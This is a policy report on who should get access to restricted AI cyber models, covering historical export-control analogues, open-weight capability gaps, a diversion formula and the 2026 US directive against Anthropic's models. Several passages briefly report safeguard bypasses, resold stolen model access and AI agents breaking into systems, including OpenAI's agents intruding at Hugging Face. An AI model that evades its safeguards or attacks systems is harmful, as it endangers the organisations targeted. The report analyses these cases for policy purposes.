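A hospital that has waited ten weeks for an approved firm's report may give up and have its own engineer download an open-weight model and run the test that afternoon. Nobody outside the hospital would then check who had asked for the test, keep a log or review the result.

People get round restrictions in three ways. Honest users build or buy a substitute. Organisations that have been sending work to a supervised service acquire the tool and run it themselves. Attackers use whatever is freely available. A restriction can push honest users and organisations into switching, but most attackers never had approved access. Blaming restriction for everything attackers do with free tools would therefore overstate the harm it does.

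### A controlled physics program and its free rival

MCNP, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. Engineers use it to design reactors and radiation shielding, but the same physics applies to nuclear weapons, so the US government controls its export. Approved individuals get it from the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which holds more than 2,000 nuclear software packages, according to FedScoop. This is what this report calls verified direct access, and it long predates the AI programmes.

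In December 2012, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released OpenMC, which does a similar job and is free for anyone to download. The developers' own account only partly supports the idea that OpenMC was an escape from export control. In *The OpenMC Monte Carlo particle transport code*, Romano and Forget explained that they wanted a program that was fast, freely available, easy for researchers to extend and written in a modern programming language. They didn't list export control as a reason. In *OpenMC*, Romano, Horelik and colleagues (2014) traced the work to a project on software for future supercomputers.

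The restrictions on MCNP were probably a minor cause of OpenMC. The MIT group wanted a freely available program, perhaps partly because MCNP was restricted. But the group also thought that many older programs ran poorly on new supercomputers, which a more generous licence would not have fixed.

OpenMC took years to become a broad substitute. In 2014 it could simulate only neutrons. *Language and design evolution of the OpenMC Monte Carlo particle transport code* (Romano, 2024) recounts that developers added photons, the particles of light and X-rays, while rewriting the program in another programming language between late 2017 and early 2019. More than 100 people have now contributed. Argonne, another US government laboratory, leads the project with MIT, and *OpenMC powers Argonne and MIT research* (Open Source For You, 2026) reports that OpenMC recently won an R&D 100 Award.

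People who can't get an MCNP licence can therefore now do this kind of simulation with other software. Switching is also fairly easy, because OpenMC reads nuclear data in the same format as MCNP and users can compare the results directly.

RSICC meanwhile lets approved users run MCNP on a monitored cloud system, with copies that won't work on any other computer. The restriction is less of a burden when users don't have to install the program, and RSICC can see who tries to access the system.

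### Encryption that the United States would not export

For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, which a well-equipped code-breaker could work out by trying them all. Foreign customers who wanted better protection had a good reason to buy elsewhere. (The US government briefly applied export law to AI models as well, in June 2026.)

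In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University reported finding 805 alternative encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in a count 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption.

Hoffman's team counted products rather than sales, so the survey can't show how many customers had switched. Some of the foreign companies would have written encryption software even without the American rules. But the count seriously weakened the argument that the rules kept foreigners from getting strong encryption, since a buyer had well over a hundred strong products to choose from. The US government relaxed the rules in January 2000.

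The weak "export-grade" ciphers outlasted the policy because programmers had left them in web software so that new versions would still work with old ones. In 2015 two groups of researchers showed that an eavesdropper could force many browsers and websites to use those ciphers and then read the encrypted traffic. The first weakness, FREAK, initially affected roughly a third of encrypted websites. The second, Logjam, affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular sites.

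Americans were exposed too, although the rules were meant to weaken only foreigners' encryption. There is no public evidence that criminals exploited either flaw before the researchers did, so the known harm is the exposure and the work of repairing browsers and servers around the world.

A restricted AI model that runs on its developer's own servers is less likely to leave this sort of problem behind, because the developer can change it for every customer at once. Nobody could recall the export-grade software that companies had shipped in the 1990s.

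### Rules for intrusion software that caught defenders

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", mainly because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. These covered systems for creating, operating or delivering such software, and the technology for developing it.

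Security researchers objected that the wording also described much of their own work. A researcher in one country who finds a flaw in a product made in another often has to explain in detail how an attacker could exploit it. The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. It then went back to negotiate changes instead of putting the rule into force.

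Some defenders responded by doing less work rather than switching tools. In September 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for demonstrating flaws that manufacturers then repair. The company cited the legal difficulty of handling the research under Japan's version of the controls. This kind of lost work is easy to overlook because counts of workarounds don't include it.

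In December 2017, Wassenaar's members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. The United States published its own rule in October 2021, with a broad licence exception for legitimate security work that made the rule one defenders could accept. It took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after members had agreed to the controls.

The controls do not seem to have stopped abusive customers from getting spyware. Israel, which follows Wassenaar's lists without being a member, licensed exports of Pegasus. Governments could buy surveillance tools with official approval, while researchers without lawyers had to guess whether they were allowed to send an email. An AI developer could make the same mistake by designing its application forms around companies with compliance departments. The volunteers who maintain open-source software would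 then be among the first to look for other tools.

### Smallpox in two freezers

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over, and since the 1980s the WHO has allowed only two sites to keep the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a Russian site, currently at the Vector institute in Siberia. Scientists can work with the live virus only at these sites, and the WHO must approve their research.

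Few intermediaries in any field are this restrictive, and the arrangement has a good record. Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978. But the arrangement missed some samples. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

Synthesis posed a bigger challenge. In January 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta published an account of how they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. They were working with a drug company that wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. A WHO advisory committee noted that the work had not needed exceptional skill, money or time.

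The WHO's restrictions didn't drive the Alberta team to synthesize horsepox, which isn't known to harm people and isn't covered by the custody rules. Critics such as the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz pointed out that a natural sample already existed in Atlanta. The case is better evidence that a restriction can become less effective when technology provides another way to get the restricted material, even if nobody sets out to evade the restriction.

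Guarding the two smallpox stocks is still worthwhile, because stealing or borrowing a live virus would be far easier than building one. But preventing misuse now depends largely on DNA suppliers, whose screening has its own weaknesses. The horsepox paper came more than thirty years after smallpox custody began, whereas developers of restricted AI models have had months before alternatives appeared.

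### Police who went elsewhere or brought the tool in-house

In June 2021 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how 42 federal agencies with law-enforcement officers used face-search technology, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with a large collection of photographs of named people. Fourteen agencies used systems that belonged to states, cities or private companies, and 13 of the 14 did not know which outside systems their staff were using.

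One agency told the GAO that its employees didn't use outside face recognition systems. It then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. The GAO later reported, in September 2023, that agencies had run about 60,000 searches on outside services before requiring any training in face recognition.

The GAO didn't establish that these officers were avoiding a stricter internal system. Many probably used an outside service because it was convenient or had more photographs. Cities that banned their own police from using face search provide clearer evidence that restriction causes diversion. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them since the city's ban, and that Austin police had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times. These are small numbers over several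 years, but they include only the cases reporters could find in the records.

Phone unlocking moved in a different direction, from a laboratory to its customers. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, makes tools that extract data from phones. Police used to send the models that were hardest to unlock to Cellebrite's own laboratories, where its staff unlocked them, an arrangement close to a managed service. In June 2019 Cellebrite announced UFED Premium, a product that let police unlock such phones on their own premises.

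Police forces understandably wanted this, because they no longer had to ship evidence or wait for someone else's staff, and the phone stayed in their custody throughout. Cellebrite gained a product it could sell to many more customers. Nobody had to evade a rule, because the intermediary decided to hand over the tool.

In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite products to unlock the phones of a journalist and of activists, and then installed spyware on some phones. Cellebrite said in February 2025 that it had stopped certain customers in Serbia from using its products. A laboratory that received those phones could have asked whose they were. But it might not have, and Cellebrite's customers were police forces under both arrangements, so the case doesn't prove that the laboratories were safer.

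Something similar could happen to AI intermediaries without any developer changing its rules. A bank that pays a security firm to test its systems every month might run an open-weight model itself to avoid the fee, the wait and the need to let outsiders into its network. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives another reason to run a model in-house, since code, logs and vulnerability reports often cannot easily leave internal systems. But the bank would have to supply its own access controls, logging, monitoring and testing.

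A large bank can do that reasonably well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who work with AI models all day, whereas the regional hospital would rely on the same two part-time staff.

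### How far behind the downloadable models are

How tempting these substitutes are depends on how good they are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI gave models two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. The other was a group of simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish without help.

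GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) from four months earlier. On the longer attacks it matched a model almost seven months older, but AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion, judging GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In its full assessment, CAISI added that GLM-5.2 was still ["significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models].

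CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

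These figures may overstate how capable the open models are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can inflate a model's score on a public test by training it, deliberately or by accident, on similar questions.

The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the restricted model Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November.

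| Comparison | Date | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks and long simulated attacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 | December 2026 | About 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |

Anthropic had predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. One company did so slightly sooner than predicted, at least on AISI's tests.

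The restricted models have improved too. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Restricting the newest model therefore still denies attackers some capability, but only for about half a year.

That half-year is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems, but open-source maintainers were still far behind with repairs in November.

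Open models are also cheaper. AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost 28 cents a task, while the comparable closed model cost $12.50. A hospital or a criminal deciding whether to apply for access has to weigh a better model against one that costs less and requires no vetting.

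Restriction might slow the development of substitutes as well as make them more attractive. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both on general sale. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, didn't respond to Axios's request for comment. If the suspicion is right, a developer that lets only a few firms see a model's raw output gives its rivals much less to copy. Restriction would then partly explain a wide gap between open and restricted models.

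### What attackers used in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC's blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about attackers who let AI models run software built for authorised security testing. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

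These attacks are faster and more persistent, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the activity is noisy and so easy to detect, although later tools may be quieter.

Attackers don't need the best model to break into an organisation's systems. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which a model given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. He said that attackers were using older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Vetting every user of Mythos 5 would not have protected that organisation.

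Lawfare likewise notes that open-weight models are now extremely useful for many offensive tasks. I think some people go too far when they conclude from such evidence that restricting the best models is pointless.

The attackers the NCSC described mostly exploited old weaknesses that organisations had left unrepaired. Restriction is instead meant to prevent attacks that find new flaws in well-maintained systems. Older open models are worse at those, but the gap is closing there too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits, for about $1,000 each.

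Resold access is a different problem from open weights. Resellers obtain accounts or keys for a commercial model, sometimes by theft, and sell access to people whom the developer would have refused or never checked. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service and reselling the access, with instructions for producing harmful content.

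A reseller is in effect an intermediary that vets nobody, and the developer can't see the reseller's customers. But the model still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can spot unusual use and cut it off.

Intermediaries could reduce or increase the resale of stolen accounts. Thieves would have fewer accounts to steal. But if honest users can't get their own, each stolen account is worth more, and some buyers may be people who would otherwise have applied openly. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models, or which commercial models the resellers offered.

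### Open tools in biology

In biology, many of the substitutes were available before anyone tried to restrict them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts and backed by about 30 governments, noted that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards, according to the report.

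*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the survey behind the 61.5 per cent figure, in which researchers found 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests that developers were not holding back the more dangerous tools.

If 23 per cent of the 57 tools had high potential for misuse, that is about 13 tools, of which eight were fully open. Because the numbers are so small, a few decisions by developers would change the percentage a great deal, and a new rule would have to cover only a handful of tools to make a difference. The rule would have to apply before release, because copies of the eight open tools will stay in circulation whatever anyone decides now.

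A vaccine team that can't get an answer from a restricted chatbot could turn to one of these specialised tools. This may work well for an honest team, and a tool that predicts protein shapes is often better at that than a chatbot. The danger depends on the particular tool, so the number of open tools is a poor guide to how much risk a restriction on chatbots would displace.

### When diversion cancels the benefit

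A short calculation shows how much diversion a developer could tolerate. It sets misuse under direct access at 1. It assumes that intermediaries cut misuse by a share *r* in the work they handle, and that a share *d* of all use goes to other channels, where each use is *k* times as risky as it would have been under direct access.

The work that stays with the intermediaries produces (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) of misuse, and the work that leaves produces *dk*. Routing reduces misuse overall only if:

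(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) + *dk* < 1

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *d* gives *d*(*k* − 1 + *r*) < *r*, so for any *k* of 1 or more the condition is:

*d* < *r*/(*k* − 1 + *r*)

If intermediaries prevent 80 per cent of misuse (*r* = 0.8) and the other channels are three times as risky (*k* = 3), the limit is 0.8/2.8, or about 29 per cent. A developer that drove away three users in ten would do slightly more harm than good, even with effective intermediaries.

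Smaller amounts of diversion also matter. If 10 per cent of use moves to other tools, the intermediaries' work produces 0.18 of the original misuse and the diverted work produces 0.3. The total is 0.48, so routing has cut misuse by about half, not by the 80 per cent one would estimate from the intermediaries' own records.

| Misuse prevented by intermediaries (*r*) | Limit on *d* if *k* = 2 | Limit if *k* = 3 | Limit if *k* = 10 |
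|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 44% | 29% | 8% |
| 95% | 49% | 32% | 10% |

With *k* = 3, making the intermediaries stricter by raising *r* from 80 to 95 per cent moves the limit only from 29 to 32 per cent. If the extra checks drove away another 5 per cent of users, misuse would usually rise. For example, the total is 0.48 with *r* at 80 per cent and diversion at 10 per cent, and about 0.49 with *r* at 95 per cent and diversion at 15 per cent.

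An unsupervised channel raises *k* because someone is more likely to misuse the tool unnoticed, while a weaker tool lowers *k* because it does less damage. If misuse were four times as likely on an open model and each case did three-quarters as much harm, *k* would be 3. If the open model then became as capable as the restricted one, *k* would rise to 4 and the limit would fall to 21 per cent. If a substitute were so weak that *k* was 1 or less, routing would reduce misuse however many people left.

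The formula assumes that the people who leave are typical users, and they may not be. Suppose ten of 1,000 users are malicious and intermediaries would stop eight of them. If all ten leave for an equally good open model and everyone else stays, only 1 per cent of use has moved, but misuse hasn't fallen at all. Attackers are more likely than honest users to leave, because they have more to lose from an identity check. Restriction mainly hinders attackers by making them use a model about half a year older.

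People who give up altogether, as Hewlett-Packard did with its contest, don't add to *d*. They produce no misuse, so a developer that looked only at misuse would count them as a success. It would have to record the security work they didn't do as a separate loss.

### What a developer could measure

Of the three quantities, *r* is the easiest to estimate, because a developer can send the same disguised test jobs to intermediaries and to organisations with direct access. The developer would still have to assume that real offenders behave roughly like the testers.

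A developer could also measure diversion by honest organisations by asking applicants who were refused, or who waited more than a month, what they used instead. If 80 of 400 said they had turned to an unsupervised model, the true share among such applicants would probably be between 16 and 24 per cent. That would be below the 29 per cent limit, provided they answered honestly and those who switched used the model about as much as everyone else. An independent body should probably run the survey, because applicants may not want to tell Anthropic that they now use a Chinese model.

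Asking managers whether their staff use other tools would not be enough, because managers may not know. The agency that wrongly told the GAO its staff used no outside face-search systems seems to have believed what it said. An organisation could check its computers and cloud bills for open-weight models before answering.

Estimating *k* for honest organisations would require access to their in-house systems. An auditor could compare the share of sessions that are unauthorised at banks that run open models themselves with the share at banks that have direct access to a restricted model. If the shares were 6 per cent and 2 per cent, the unsupervised channel would be about three times as risky, before allowing for the open model being weaker. The banks with the worst records would be the least likely to volunteer, so the true ratio might be higher.

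Nobody can currently measure how many attackers a restriction diverts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that a developer sees misuse only of its own models. Capable attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. Investigators who respond to break-ins could record which model the attacker used when the evidence shows it. Agencies such as the NCSC could then publish how many attacks involved open models, resold accounts and approved accounts. Those figures would show which channels attackers use most, but not which channel a particular attacker would have chosen if the restricted model had been open to everyone.

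## Who appoints the intermediaries and who can overrule them

Even if intermediaries worked perfectly, somebody would have to decide which firms may run the restricted model. That decision could bring one security firm a lot of business and leave its competitor with weaker tools. It would also determine which firms a regional hospital could hire.

### The charge that AI companies pick winners

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete for access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The article added that selective access suits the AI companies commercially, because they can keep dangerous abilities from criminals and still charge for them.

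Some firms understandably objected. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model across its Glasswing programme. It named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, among the first partners, while their competitors could only ask to join.

Immature safeguards are a good reason to have a list of who gets access, but they don't show that the developer should write the list or keep its reasons private. The usual argument is that a developer that can't safely release a model to everyone must give it to a few or to nobody, and giving it to nobody leaves defenders worse off, so somebody has to choose.

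The charge is weaker now than in June, because Anthropic publishes its entry requirements and any testing firm can apply. But Anthropic sells its own scanner, Claude Security, so it decides whether to approve firms that may compete with it.

### What happened in June 2026

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on AI security, on 2 June. Developers may let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government systems, decides which models are covered, using classified tests. Participation is voluntary. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or create any rights that can be enforced in court.

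A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on 11 June about having bypassed the safeguards, and that at least five other companies also called. The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models.

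That evening the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as barring every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who work for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realising the letter would have this effect, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

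Officials said the bypass exposed dangerous abilities, but they also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Anthropic's response had damaged trust. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details.

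Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the directive. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he told reporters that hardly anyone in cybersecurity thought the facts justified it. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask it to find every security bug, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

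Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has an interest in the outcome. But Anthropic's tests of other models support him, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic gave no specific findings. An official told Axios that other models weren't national-security threats because they fell below the bar set by Mythos. That explains why the government was watching Anthropic more closely, but not why a bypass that revealed only what weaker models could already do was a reason to withdraw Fable 5. A US official said that the government had run its own tests, which may have found something worse, but the public evidence favours Stamos.

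The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals.

Under US export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could argue that rivals can copy a model by collecting enough answers, but it said in earlier guidance that potential access to a technology isn't a release. A company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

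On 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI agreed to it because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who the partners were, but ABC News reported that the administration had approved all of the roughly 20 customers.

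Hours later, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 US institutions. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the more dangerous model came back first, presumably because officials could see exactly who would use it.

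Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A US official told Axios that the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate and prompted further ones. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers judged both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if officials wanted even stronger safeguards or disagreed among themselves.

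### The rules that followed

In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report.

The executive order had called for a framework for reviewing new models, and the White House presented one to leading AI companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it but that the administration didn't plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Sources also couldn't tell which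 "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) examined the remaining unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*.

A security firm that wants to serve hospitals can't read all the rules that might decide whether it gets the newest model. Anthropic publishes its own rules, but the government also takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest tier and could restrict a model after Anthropic has approved the firm.

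### Four possible appointing authorities

Developers and governments already share the job of appointing intermediaries, but an independent body could take it over. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that such a body, with both private and public members, might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects in general in the medium term. It didn't offer to give up its choice of users.

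In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of powerful AI because the security risks are real, but he worries that power will concentrate in intelligence agencies whose work outsiders can't check. He therefore favours independent evaluators and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. He also reports that the White House is pursuing a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry polices itself.

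The fourth option is accreditation, as used for testing laboratories. An accreditation body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service regularly sends assessors to check a laboratory against a published standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025. Any laboratory that meets the standard can qualify. Anthropic already relies on this method to some extent, since a testing firm can support its application with accreditation from CREST, from the British government's CHECK scheme or from FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services.

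### Conflicts of interest

A developer that appoints intermediaries chooses among its own customers, so it has a reason to favour firms that spend heavily on its models and to be slow to suspend them. It also has a strong reason to avoid scandal, since a serious attack through an approved firm could lead to another directive.

Government agencies don't profit from selling models, but they can have other conflicts of interest. The NSA protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit when some flaws remain unpatched. Under the executive order, the NSA helps run a clearinghouse that coordinates finding flaws and distributing patches, and the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. A civilian agency would have less of a conflict.

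An independent body needs money and access to models, and both would probably come from developers. An endowment like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS would at least spare the body from asking developers for money each year. An industry body may also make entry expensive for newcomers if established security firms set the requirements.

Accreditation bodies and certification companies usually charge the organisations they inspect. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone until regulators discovered it in 2010. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. Its inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and missed the fraud. An AI scheme could copy published accreditation standards but assign assessors at random, collect their fees through a common fund and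 make some visits unannounced.

### Appeal

| Appointing authority | Closest existing example | What a refused firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic's verification programme | Reapply to Anthropic after seven days |
| Government | US export licensing | Appeal to a senior Commerce official, with very limited access to the courts |
| Independent body | FINRA, the private regulator that US stockbroking firms must join | Appeal within FINRA, then to a federal agency, then to a federal court |
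| Accreditation scheme | Accreditation bodies for laboratories | Appeal to people who didn't make the original decision |

Reapplying to Anthropic may help a firm that sent the wrong document, but it's much less useful for one that thinks Anthropic misjudged it, because Anthropic also decides the new application. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs to act quickly when somebody has stolen an account, but its published rules don't provide for outside review of its decision afterwards.

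Anthropic has asked the government for more protection than it offers applicants for access. In its statement on the directive, it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A security firm applying for access could reasonably ask Anthropic to hold its decision to the same standards.

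FINRA's process is the most independent of the four, but a case can take years. A security firm that lost access to its model while testing a hospital would need an answer within days. A sensible rule would let the developer suspend a firm immediately, but require the developer to give written reasons within two days and an outside panel to confirm or end the suspension within two weeks. Meanwhile, another approved firm could finish the hospital's test.

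### Liability when an intermediary errs

Suppose an approved firm accidentally shuts down a client hospital's record system, or one of its operators uses the model to attack a bank. The hospital could sue the firm for breach of contract. The bank has no contract with the firm, so it might have to prove negligence. Either might also try to sue whoever approved the firm.

A claim against the authority would be difficult under most of the four arrangements. Anthropic's published programme rules don't specify who pays for such harm, although firms serving clients must also accept a separate partner agreement. US law generally protects the federal government from damages claims over its officials' policy judgements, and American courts have given FINRA similar protection for its regulatory decisions. Certification companies are more exposed, but the outcome depends on the country. In 2017 Germany's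 highest civil court rejected a claim against TÜV Rheinland over PIP's implants, while in 2021 a Paris appeal court found the company negligent.

It is reasonable to give the appointing authority some protection from liability, since it might approve only the largest firms if it had to pay for every mistake. But full protection would give it less reason to inspect carefully. Requiring firms to carry insurance would help. If a firm caused $40 million of damage and could pay only $5 million, its victims would bear the other $35 million unless it was insured. Insurers would also have a financial reason to check how the firm supervises its operators. They might refuse to insure small firms at first, because nobody yet has good figures on how often these accidents happen.

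### Foreign and small applicants

The June directive treated a researcher in London the same as a foreign engineer in Anthropic's office. A British security firm could have met all of Anthropic's requirements and still lost access to the model overnight. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. It also reported that US officials had worried about an earlier Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

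A government may have intelligence about such links that a developer lacks, which is a good reason to involve it. But each government will put its own country's hospitals and power stations first. If only American officials can veto an intermediary, foreign hospitals have little say over a service they may come to need.

Accreditation works better across borders. Under international agreements, accreditation bodies in many countries recognise one another's work, so a laboratory doesn't need a new assessment for each foreign customer. Anthropic's acceptance of CHECK shows that a US developer can use a foreign government's judgement of a firm's competence. Accreditation can't establish whether a firm answers to a hostile state, though, so somebody would still have to check its ownership.

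Anthropic has separate requirements for smaller testing firms, which is fairer than asking all of them for an expensive accreditation. The government's process seems less open to small companies. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, and smaller AI developers feared that customers would prefer models with government approval.

However, the executive order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate. A government can pay for this help, but an accreditation body can't. Government funding would be useful to the regional hospital no matter who chose its security firm.

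### Political use

There is no proof that the June directive was political retaliation. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, but Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Amazon's warning is a plausible reason for officials to act quickly.

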